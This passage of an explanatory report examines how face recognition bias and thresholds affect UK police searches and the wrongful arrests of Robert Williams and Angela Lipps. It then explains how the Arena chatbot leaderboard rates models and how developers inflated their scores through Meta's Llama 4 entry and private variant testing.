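Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered them to use a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. Forces complained of getting fewer leads, and the order lasted only until the following month. Wilding and Boffey found in NPCC documents that the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14% at the higher threshold. One complaint was that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

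The software and the database stayed the same after the order. Changing the threshold alone removed three-quarters of the results. Nobody could have predicted this from NIST's one-to-many ranking, because NIST sets the false positive rate at 0.3% for every algorithm.

Neither percentage counts correct matches, but NPL's figures allow a rough check on the quality of the lost results. At 0.9, the strictest setting in NPL's table, Cognitec's software still found 91.9% of the people who were in the gallery. Suppose it did as well on the stills that police submit, and the chiefs set the threshold no higher than 0.9. Since only 14% of searches returned anybody, the suspect could have been in the gallery in at most about 15% of them (0.14 / 0.919). On those assumptions, of the 56 in every 100 searches that returned a "potential match" at the old threshold, at least about 41 returned only people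 other than the suspect.

The forces would probably answer that stills from the street are much worse than NPL's pictures, so real suspects get low scores and a strict threshold excludes them. That is also plausible, and it is the usual reason for searching without a threshold in criminal investigations. Both explanations may be partly right. To settle the question, the police would have to count how many of the extra leads investigators later confirmed, and the figures Wilding and Boffey quote don't include this.

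Pete Fussey, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's early street trials, told the two reporters that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept the bias. NPL points out that a false match in a retrospective search may make someone in the gallery a suspect, but does not affect the unknown person in the probe image.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the reporters the current threshold. But the Home Office says that at the police setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In NPL's test, Cognitec's software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or below. If the Home Office's figure comes from that test, at least one in ten police searches for a Black woman outside the gallery returns a stranger, and the overall FPIR is at least nine times the one NIST uses for its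 ranking. For a white woman outside the gallery, at most a few searches in a hundred return a stranger if the setting is 0.75 or higher. The Home Office describes this disparity as the algorithm being more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

### The people who check the matches

The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match before anyone acts on it. After the NPL results, the police reissued the training and guidance. The NPCC's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from PND face searches as of November 2025. This is limited evidence, since a force has to recognise its mistake before it can report one. Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice, links retrospective search to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

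The department also asked the police inspectorate to look at how forces use the technology. CaraComp (2026), which sells face comparison software, summarised the findings in November 2026. Officers had sometimes relied too heavily on a potential match without enough other checks, and forces did not always record their searches, so somebody could become a suspect without any documented reason. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, so officers had to judge the results of more than 200,000 searches. The share with a possible match was 56% in 2024, although the newer count may include searches on forces' own systems.

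Ministers knew of the problem in October 2024 and NPL delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the problem only a week or so before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

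### A balanced gallery and a custody database

NPL's gallery contained about 30,000 pictures from each of the six groups in the tables. This is the right design for comparing how the software treats different groups. If most of the pictures were of white men, a white man's probe would be compared with far more possible lookalikes than anybody else's, and the test could not separate the software's bias from the effect of the mix. But the design poorly predicts how many false matches the police will get, because no custody database has equal numbers from each group.

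NPL found that most of the strangers a search returns belong to the same group as the person in the probe. So for a still of a Black woman, the number of pictures of Black women in the gallery matters most. NPL cites figures in which Black women account for 1% of arrests and white men for 69%. If the 19 million pictures had the same mix, they would include about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many as in NPL's gallery, and 13 million of white men, 440 times as many.

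The gallery-size formula shows what this does at a Cognitec threshold of 0.75. In the test, 1.6% of searches for white men returned a stranger. With 440 times as many white men to match,

1 − (1 − 0.016)^440 ≈ 99.9%

For Black women, the rate goes from 38.5% to about 95%. The gap between the groups nearly disappears, only because almost everybody gets a false match. At 0.8, the calculation can't give a useful estimate for white men, because NPL recorded no false matches for them and multiplying zero by 440 still gives zero.

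These figures are rough. The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and that everyone in a group is equally easy to confuse, when usually a few people cause most of the false matches. Arrests in one period also differ from the contents of a database built up over many years. But the calculation shows why a buyer can't treat the gap in NPL's table, or the lack of one, as a forecast for the database.

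NPL calculated who the false top candidates would be at a threshold of 0.7 for different mixes of probes, and concluded that the mix can have a larger effect than the software's bias. When the six groups were equally common among the probes, 37% of the false candidates were Black women. When the probes followed the arrest figures, the share fell to 9%, which is still nine times Black women's share of arrests. Both calculations used a balanced gallery, so neither describes the real database.

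Who appears in the probe images depends partly on which forces search most. In 2023–24, the Metropolitan Police made 31,078 face searches on the database, Greater Manchester Police 5,290, Police Scotland 3,813 and South Wales Police 1,727, according to Home Office figures given by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. London's suspects therefore strongly influence whose faces the system returns.

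### Repeated, old and missing pictures

The 180,000 custody pictures in NPL's gallery came from about 116,000 people, because some had been arrested more than once. Extra pictures of a person help the police find the right match, since one may have an angle or expression close to the still. NPL cites international guidance that suggests including them. But extra pictures also give the software more chances to match that person to a still of somebody else. Someone with five custody pictures is therefore more likely to be falsely matched than someone with one, though not five times as likely, because the five pictures are alike.

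On NIST's corrected data, one recent photograph of each person worked better than all of that person's photographs combined, so adding pictures does not always help, even with true matches.

An old gallery photograph lowers the match score of the right person. NPL's volunteers had their portraits and other photographs taken in the same year, so its results don't measure the effect of ageing. With good software the loss is small for adults, as NIST's results on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart showed. Software is much more likely to miss somebody who was arrested at 14 and filmed at 24, as the Clearview results that Grother presented showed.

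The database also lacks some pictures it should have. Police Professional's *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected* reported that a software fault made Police Scotland save custody pictures below the recommended size and then compress them, which left a sizeable portion of those from 2019 to 2024 unsearchable. A search for someone shown in these pictures would return strangers or nothing, however good the algorithm is.

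The database also holds pictures it should not. Wilding and Milmo found in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the gallery included large numbers of people never charged with a crime. According to Computer Weekly, estimates of how many pictures the police hold unlawfully range from "hundreds of thousands" to "probably several million". The higher estimate came from a former biometrics commissioner. Everyone in these pictures could be falsely matched in any search.

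### From 180,000 pictures to 19 million

The PND is about 105 times the size of NPL's gallery, and IDEMIA's perfect score looks less secure at that scale. Zero false matches in 3,914 searches is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.08%, which would become about 8% on a gallery the size of the PND.

NIST's tests are closer in size to the PND. Its mugshot galleries go up to 12 million people, and one held 26.1 million pictures, more than the PND. At 12 million people, the best algorithms find the right person in almost every search. Gallery size matters less when the software only has to rank the right person first than when the owner also has to raise the threshold as the gallery grows to limit false positives.

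Teo Canmetin, Juliette Zaccour and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute note in Tech Policy Press that some tools search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. In 2025, Rocher and other colleagues published a method for predicting accuracy at population sizes that nobody has tested. They measure how often a technique picks out the right person in small populations, fit a two-parameter statistical model to the results, and extend the curve to larger populations. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher draw on this research to warn that accuracy in nationwide policing could fall much further than benchmarks suggest, but they give no figure, so the warning is hard to weigh. For custody portraits, NIST's gallery of 12 million people gives reason to doubt that accuracy would fall sharply at the size of the PND, at least for the best software, so the warning applies more strongly to the internet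 tools.

NPL's figures for IDEMIA allow a similar crude forecast. Raising the threshold by about 150 points roughly halves the FPIR, from 10% at 1,860 to 5% at 2,010, and from 2% at 2,212 to 1% at 2,343. If the pattern continues, the FPIR at 3,500, which NPL gives as an example of a safe threshold, would be about 0.005%. On a gallery 105 times as large, it would be about 0.5%, or one search in 200.

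Any such forecast is weak because it assumes that the people added to the gallery resemble those in the small test and that the pictures stay as good. The PND adds mostly white men to a balanced sample, and the probes in NPL's test had about 200 pixels between the eyes, far more than NIST's mugshots or border pictures. Blurred stills would lower the scores of true matches towards 3,500, while the larger gallery would raise the scores of false ones.

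### The move to IDEMIA

According to its companion summary on IDEMIA, the Home Office chose the company's algorithm through an open competition, in which it ran the bidders' algorithms in its own test environment and used the results as selection criteria. It did not choose from a league table, although IDEMIA does well in NIST's. NPL then tested the version selected for deployment on the same faces used to test the product it would replace. The department will base the settings on NPL's results and other evidence, and says it will monitor the system in use.

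This is much better evidence than a ranking. The buyer knows which version it tested, has error rates for each group at a range of thresholds, and can compare the old product with the new one. But the summary doesn't describe the pictures used in the competition, and NPL's test was too easy to show where IDEMIA's algorithm starts to fail. A trial with real stills of suspects whose identity the police later confirmed would be more informative than another test on which the algorithm gets a perfect score.

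The police still choose the threshold with the better software. The Home Office says that policing can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". Forces that want more leads could ask for a lower threshold, as they did in 2024. If it went far enough below the safe range, some of the differences between groups would return.

The algorithm's rollout has been delayed. In December 2025 the Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026 and expected to have the algorithm in service that year. When an MP asked in March 2026 when forces would get it, the minister Sarah Jones began with the inspectorate's review, in a reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, says that forces will be able to roll it out "from next year". It also calls the algorithm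 "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The department's 2025 summary claimed only that there were settings with no significant differences between groups.

The same announcement includes promises of a law on police face recognition, a requirement for rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. If those rules had been in place in 2024, the watchdog might have asked the NPCC to justify lowering the threshold again.

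## Robert Williams and searches from poor images

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) estimates that the picture that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams had between 17 and 20 pixels between the eyes. The photographs NPL used to test the police database software had about 200. King, a biometrics researcher whom Williams's lawyers paid to study the search, knew of no large test on faces as small as the one in the Williams picture.

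Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, was the first person publicly reported to have been wrongly arrested because of a false face match, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU helped bring his lawsuit.

### From the shop video to the arrest

On October 2, 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor gave video and three stills to the police. The thief wore a baseball cap, shadows fell across his face, and the camera filmed him at an angle. In March 2019 the Detroit police sent the stills to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst chose one, cropped it and searched about 49 million images, including photos from current and expired driving licences, arrests and prisons.

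The search software came from DataWorks Plus and runs other companies' algorithms. Michigan used two, one made by Rank One (now ROC) in about 2018 and one made by NEC in about 2011. Each returned 243 candidates, the fixed number it gives whenever it returns any. Williams appeared once in the 486 results, when Rank One's algorithm ranked the photograph from his expired licence ninth. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery, but neither algorithm listed it. The analyst also tried an FBI system, which returns either 50 candidates or none, and it returned none.

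King thinks the missing photograph should have been an obvious warning, because both licence pictures were sharp and taken in controlled conditions. Bhatta and colleagues' method also relies on the idea that the right person's other photographs should rank near the top.

The analyst then compared the old licence photograph with the still. Of the 13 features on her form, she marked eight as hidden or only partly visible. She found the other five (eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair) consistent, and rated the still "poor". A supervisor who received only those two pictures approved the match in four minutes. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, the chance of accepting at least one from a list of 486 is 1 − 0.99^486, or more than 99%, which is much higher than in the National Academies' calculation for a list of 50.

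Michigan's report to Detroit carried a warning in bold capitals that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. The Detroit detective, Donald Bussa, did little to investigate it, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). He didn't check where Williams had been at the time of the theft, when Williams was on his way home from work outside the city. Nobody took statements from people who had been in the shop, or looked for fingerprints or DNA. Bussa believed the same thief had robbed other shops, but he didn't tell the magistrate that a number plate from those thefts had no connection to Williams.

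Instead he arranged a photo line-up. The witness was an employee of Shinola's security contractor who had never seen the thief in person and had only watched the same video. The police had told her that face recognition had produced the lead, and she picked Williams while looking at a still from the video. Bussa wrote in his warrant request that face recognition "came back with a hit".

Officers arrested Williams outside his house on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective on the case decided Williams was not the man in the video. James Craig, then the police chief, called the investigation "sloppy" and guessed that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police relied on it alone.

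### What the still had lost

The shop's camera recorded 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but the thief's face filled only about 43 by 44 of them. An adult's eyes are roughly 63 millimetres apart, so each pixel covered more than 3 millimetres of his face. A mole or the fold of an eyelid doesn't show up at that scale. Each pixel in NPL's photographs covered about a third of a millimetre.

In 2010, Brendan Klare, a co-founder of Rank One, and Anil Jain classified facial features by the resolution at which they become visible, and King applies their scheme to the still. With fewer than 30 pixels between the eyes, an examiner can judge skin tone, sex and general appearance. It takes 30 to 75 pixels to measure the proportions between the eyes, nose and mouth, and more than 75 to see freckles. The still was therefore good enough to show a Black man with facial hair, but not to identify him.

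Other problems remove more detail:

- **Blur.** A head moving at 30 centimetres a second travels a centimetre in a thirtieth of a second, which is a common exposure time for video. On a face this small, that smears every point across about three pixels.
- **Compression.** Video software saves space by discarding fine variations in brightness within small blocks of pixels, often eight on a side. One such block would cover nearly the whole of one eye here.
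- **Angle.** A turned head hides part of the face and changes the apparent distances between features. Only one of the thief's ears was visible.
- **Light.** Shadow hides some features and makes the face darker than in a licence photograph. King and his colleague Kevin Bowyer had found that pairs of pictures with very different face brightness get lower similarity scores.

The software also needs a larger picture than the still provided. A network that takes faces of 112 by 112 pixels needs 12,544 pixels, and the still had about 1,900. The software makes up the difference by interpolation, which estimates each new pixel from its neighbours and so adds no information about the thief. King thinks commercial networks accept somewhat smaller faces, but even those would need at least two and a half times as many pixels as the camera recorded.

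All this lowers the right person's score, because the details that distinguish him from others are gone. The search can then go wrong even if no stranger's score rises. Suppose that with a sharp probe the right person scores 0.80 and the most similar stranger in the gallery scores 0.50. With a poor probe, they might score 0.45 and 0.48. The stranger now ranks higher, and any threshold low enough to return the right person also returns the stranger.

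Vendors told King at trade shows that some products work reliably with 35 pixels between the eyes when the light and pose are nearly ideal, and that false matches become much more likely with fewer pixels.

### What NIST had measured by then

By 2019, NIST had found that leading algorithms were more than 99% accurate at matching high-quality portraits, according to PBS's 2020 report *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. Neither of Michigan's algorithms was clearly among them.

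NEC was among the leaders in NIST's 2018 tests, but Michigan's NEC software was about seven years older. King thinks it probably predated the neural networks behind the improvement. A buyer who saw NEC near the top of the table would have learned almost nothing about the product Michigan was using.

Rank One's algorithm was recent, and NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences included two of the company's entries. According to the ACLU, both wrongly matched Black people at far higher rates than white people. NEC had not entered the part of the study that measured false matches. The study used only good photographs, so it didn't test either company's software on images like a shadowed face under a cap. King quotes NIST's advice in the study that it is "incumbent upon the system owner to know their algorithm" and that measuring it on the owner's pictures is usually worthwhile. DataWorks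 Plus had also warned Detroit in its bid that pictures with a bad angle or bad light might be "unsearchable" without correction.

In 2017, NIST had already published results from a test closer to Detroit's problem, in which dozens of algorithms searched for faces from video in a gallery of 48,000 images. The algorithms did far better at well-lit places where people face forward, such as airport boarding gates, than at sporting events, where light is poor and people look in all directions. Michigan's gallery was about a thousand times as large as NIST's.

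The successor to that test is NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), which covers compressed and low-resolution video, cameras mounted high up and people filmed from more than 300 metres away. One of its scenarios is footage from a crime scene such as a convenience store, much like the Williams case. Developers each submitted one algorithm in spring 2024 and up to two more by early September. By July of that year, they had received report cards showing how their software did in the first round. NIST planned to publish its report by early 2025, but the test's web page still showed no results in May 2026, so police forces could not use the test to compare products.

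### Experiments with degraded faces

Researchers have tried to fill the gap by degrading good pictures. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) modelled their test on a police line-up. They tested two research models, FaceNet and ArcFace, on real photographs from the internet and on 200,000 computer-generated images of 8,000 invented people. The models had to match each probe image to one of six mugshot-style portraits, one showing the same person and five showing the most similar other faces in the collection. A random guess would be right 16.7% of the time.

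| Probe image | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 82.7% |
| Synthetic, clean | 75.5% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic, dark glasses or mask | 68.2% | 91.4% |
| Synthetic, head turned more than 30 degrees | 70.5% | 93.8% |
| Synthetic, low light | 75.1% | 95.9% |
| Synthetic, all three problems | 63.1% | 88.4% |

Earlier studies had reported 95% to 99% accuracy for the same two models. Much of the drop comes from the lookalikes in the line-up. Replacing them with less similar faces raised FaceNet's accuracy on clean synthetic images from 75.5% to 94.9%. A candidate list is like the harder test, because the software has chosen everyone on it for looking like the probe. FaceNet was more accurate on white faces (81.0%) than on Black faces (76.0%), while ArcFace was nearly equal (96.6% and 96.2%). Both models are now old. Low light alone made almost no difference, perhaps because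 a rendered dark scene has none of the noise of a cheap camera.

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, measured false matches as well as misses. They generated 50,000 faces, used software to label them by race and sex, and discarded images of children and faces they couldn't edit, which left about 44,500. In each run, ArcFace searched a gallery of 167 faces for 167 probe images, of which 83 showed someone in the gallery and 84 did not. They repeated this 256 times while varying contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution one at a time.

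Misses rose as the pictures got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common when the picture was close to its original quality and fell as it deteriorated, although low contrast and excessive brightness could still produce many. The highest miss rates were about 20 times the highest false match rates.

Black women tended to get the most false matches and white men often got the fewest, but these gaps shrank as image quality fell. Asian and Black women were generally the most likely to be missed, and those gaps grew as quality fell. Cuellar and her colleagues plot these differences as curves without giving rates for each group, so their size is hard to judge.

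King expects poor probes to produce more wrong candidates, but Cuellar and her colleagues found fewer false matches because they kept the threshold fixed. When a bad picture lowered every score, fewer strangers passed. Michigan's system always filled its list, however low the scores were. The FBI's system was able to return no candidates, and did. King suspects that it couldn't extract reliable features from the still. So a police force that searches without a threshold can't assume from the 2025 result that poor images will give it fewer false matches.

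The experiment's tiny gallery of 167 faces also limits what police can learn from it, as does the fact that real stills usually have several faults at once. Cuellar and her colleagues also conclude that face recognition remains much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, citing a false positive rate of 0.0001%, compared with 0.1% for fingerprints. But 0.0001%, or one in a million, is a rate that NIST sets in advance for some of its one-to-one tests, not a measured result. At that rate, a search of 49 million images would return about 49 wrong ones.

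### Whether the best on clean images are best on poor ones

ArcFace beat FaceNet in every row of the line-up test, and its lead grew from 20 points on clean synthetic faces to 25 when all three problems occurred together. So when two algorithms come from different generations of software, the one that does better on clean pictures probably does better on bad pictures too. Michigan could reasonably have used NIST's ranking as a reason to replace an engine from 2011.

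The ranking is a much weaker guide for comparing the leading algorithms of one generation. NEC-3 led on mugshots in NIST's 2019 comparison but did badly on photographs from the internet. Singal reported that the leaders still differed between sets of pictures in NIST's one-to-one results of September 2026. Nobody has published a recent ranking on shop-camera stills, so a police force choosing among the current top ten would have to test them on its own stills.

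The newest algorithms can match pictures that older ones could not. Grother's searches for his own portrait succeeded with his face in shadow and in full profile. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, by Singal (2026), brings together evidence from NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. A quality score is a program's estimate, usually from a single picture, of how well that picture will match. In these tests, some pictures with poor scores still matched.

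King recommends a quality gate, which rejects a probe image before the search if its resolution, brightness or contrast is too low. A strict gate would also reject some pictures that a modern algorithm could have matched. In his talk *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches* (King, 2023), he argued for such a gate and asked for stronger safeguards, particularly in low-level crimes. The theft of five watches in the Williams case was a crime of that kind, and losing the lead would have done little harm.

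The 2026 finding, which also concerns misses, shows that a search from a poor picture may still find the right person. But a police force also needs to know how often such a search lists a convincing lookalike when the right person isn't in the gallery. The tests that Singal describes give no reason to think it is safe to search a gallery of millions, with no threshold, for a face with 17 pixels between the eyes.

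Guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association call for a human expert to first judge whether a picture is suitable for a search, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a paper that defends face recognition as one tool within an ordinary investigation. In Michigan, the analyst rated the picture poor, but the lead went to Detroit anyway.

### Detroit's new rules

Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 in June 2024, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The city had already tightened its policy so that a match could not be the only basis for an arrest. Under that policy, police still arrested two more Detroiters because of false matches, according to Metro Times, a local newspaper.

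The earlier rule was easy to satisfy, because detectives could add a line-up to the match and count it as separate evidence. It isn't separate. The software picks a face for its resemblance to the person in the video, so a witness who compares the line-up with the video, or with a memory of the thief, will tend to pick that face too. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the result "a rigged lineup". Under the agreement:

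- Police need independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold a line-up, and can't get a warrant from a match and a line-up alone. Two supervisors must approve the request.
- Witnesses see one photograph at a time and state how confident they are. Police may not tell them about the face match or show them the photograph that the software returned.
- Analysts must record the quality of the probe, and how many other photographs of the candidate were in the gallery but did not come up. Prosecutors get these forms if anyone is charged.
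- The department must check every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The police chief at the time called the policy a national best practice. The rule about other photographs would have drawn attention to Williams's missing licence picture, and the rule about evidence would have prevented the line-up. The ACLU's summary includes no minimum quality for a probe, so Detroit's police may still be able to search from an image like Shinola's if they document its poor quality.

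### Angela Lipps

The rules apply to only one city. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. In September 2026 she sued Fargo and one of its detectives, Lucas Heck, for $10 million (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

A woman had used a fake US Army identity card to take tens of thousands of dollars from other people's accounts. An investigator in the neighbouring city of West Fargo searched with the card's photograph, and the software returned a picture from Lipps's social media as a potential lead, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). West Fargo police use Clearview AI, which has a gallery of billions of photographs from the internet, and described the result as a potential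 suspect "with similar features", according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

This time the probe was a picture from an identity card, not a distant face in a shop, and the search took place six years after Michigan's. But a forged card may show the thief, someone else or an invented face, so even a perfect match to the card would not have shown who was standing in the bank. Lipps says the woman in the surveillance video had a different build, facial features and tattoos.

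A Fargo detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Fargo police did not contact her before the arrest. She spent about six months in custody, first in Tennessee, where she also faced alleged probation violations in an unrelated case, and then in North Dakota, where she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. She says she lost her home and her car.

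Fargo's police first denied any wrongdoing. In March 2026 the chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes and apologised to the community, though not to Lipps. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had sent the surveillance pictures to the state's own face recognition system. Zibolski has banned use of West Fargo's software and wants a supervisor to check for missing steps before a case goes to prosecutors. The city declined to comment on the lawsuit, and no court has ruled on it.

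The ban deals with the less important mistake, because the state system would also have returned candidates, and a detective could have made the same error by taking the first plausible one for the thief. The supervisor's review is more useful if it leads someone to check where the suspect was. Lipps was released on Christmas Eve because her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Under Detroit's rules, the detective would have needed independent evidence against her before asking for the warrant.

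## Chatbot leaderboards: when the developer chooses the entry

A face search has a right answer, so NIST can count errors. A request such as "write a polite reply to this customer" has many acceptable answers, and the best-known ranking of language models is based on people's votes for the answers they prefer. The ranking began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that it had collected more than 10 million votes by June 2026.

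### From votes to a rating

A visitor types a request and gets two answers, labelled A and B, from two models that Arena has picked. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, declaring a tie or pressing "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

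Counting wins alone would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each language model a rating, R, and assumes that only the difference between two ratings affects who wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On this scale a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), an analysis of Arena's votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out the "both are bad" votes.

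If A is rated 50 points above B, its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 0.57. A would win about 57 of every 100 comparisons and B about 43, with ties split between them.

| Rating gap | Higher-rated model wins | Lower-rated model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 52% | 48% |
| 22 points | 53% | 47% |
| 50 points | 57% | 43% |
| 100 points | 64% | 36% |
| 400 points | 91% | 9% |

A company that changes supplier to gain 50 points on Arena can expect people to prefer the old model's answer more than four times in ten, assuming its staff ask similar questions to Arena's visitors and like similar answers.

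Each rating also comes with a confidence interval. Beside a model's rank, Arena shows a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could hold given all the models' intervals. Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied. A model in third place might have a spread from first to eighth, which a vendor omits if it quotes only the rank.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena throws out conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its name, and most copies of very common prompts, before it counts votes. In May 2026 it began to include votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, and it now corrects for both biases.

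Even after correction, a ranking based on people's preferences doesn't check whether the answers are true. Someone who asks about tax law may not know which answer is right. One researcher quoted by The Decoder found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower on the site, while some small models with little real-world knowledge ranked near the top.

### The Llama 4 entry

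In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" in a post that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Elo is the chess rating system that LMArena originally used. The score put the experimental version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

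The entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", wasn't the model people could download. After complaints, Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). Users had noticed that the public version didn't write like that, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena then tested the public version, which came 32nd (TechEdt, *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*), below many older models.

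People preferred the experimental version's answers, so its score was accurate, but customers couldn't get that version. The Essex assessment has a similar weakness, since its NIST results may not apply to the version on the vans.

Meta defended its entry by telling reporters that it tried out all kinds of versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open one. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry correctly. But a reader of the launch post would have needed to know that "experimental chat version" meant a different model from the open one. Arena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised new rules (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena shares the blame because it had ranked a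 model that the public couldn't use.

By April 2026 Arena's rules covered this case. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and to release it within two weeks. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. The rules don't specify how Arena would detect a difference, though votes on the public version would probably expose a gap as large as Maverick's.

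### How many entries each developer tried

Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 anonymous models on Arena in the month before the Llama 4 launch. They had collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March and worked out which company was behind each unnamed model. Google had 10 and the startup Reka had one, and they found none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images, bringing its total to 43.

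A developer could test many variants on Arena, see the scores privately, and release only the version it liked best. Arena didn't require the developer to publish those private scores.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which sells language models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began looking into Arena when one of their open models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its commercial rivals. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their numbers, and Arena did check them.

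Singh and colleagues also measured how Arena's data was divided among developers. Every comparison gives the developers a real user's prompt, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep all the prompts the model receives. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, but no Reka model ever exceeded 3.3%. Private variants add to the imbalance because each one collects its own prompts. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

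To measure how much Arena prompts help, the researchers trained a model several times on the same training budget, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of difficult Arena prompts, when trained with no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. This should worry buyers most, because it means a developer can climb the ranking without its model getting any better at the buyer's work.

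### The best of 27

When a developer tests several variants and publishes only the best score, that score is inflated even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some variants will score higher by luck.

The size of the effect depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a rating. For a model with n votes against opponents of about its own strength, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points if nobody votes for a tie. (Each vote carries information of 1/4 on the natural logarithmic scale, so the standard error on that scale is 2/√n, and one unit of the scale is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points.) With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model, the standard error is about 11 points.

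Suppose a developer enters 27 variants whose true rating is 1300. Their measured ratings will scatter around 1300 with a standard deviation of about 11. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured rating will be around 1322. Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 47%.

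| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 standard errors | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.2 standard errors | 25 points | 14 points |

An extra 22 points means winning 53 comparisons in 100 instead of 50, which few users would notice, but on a crowded leaderboard it can move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

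The excess shrinks as new votes come in after a model's public release. If Arena keeps the old votes and adds an equal number of new ones, about half of the 22-point excess disappears. Dropping the old votes would remove all of it.

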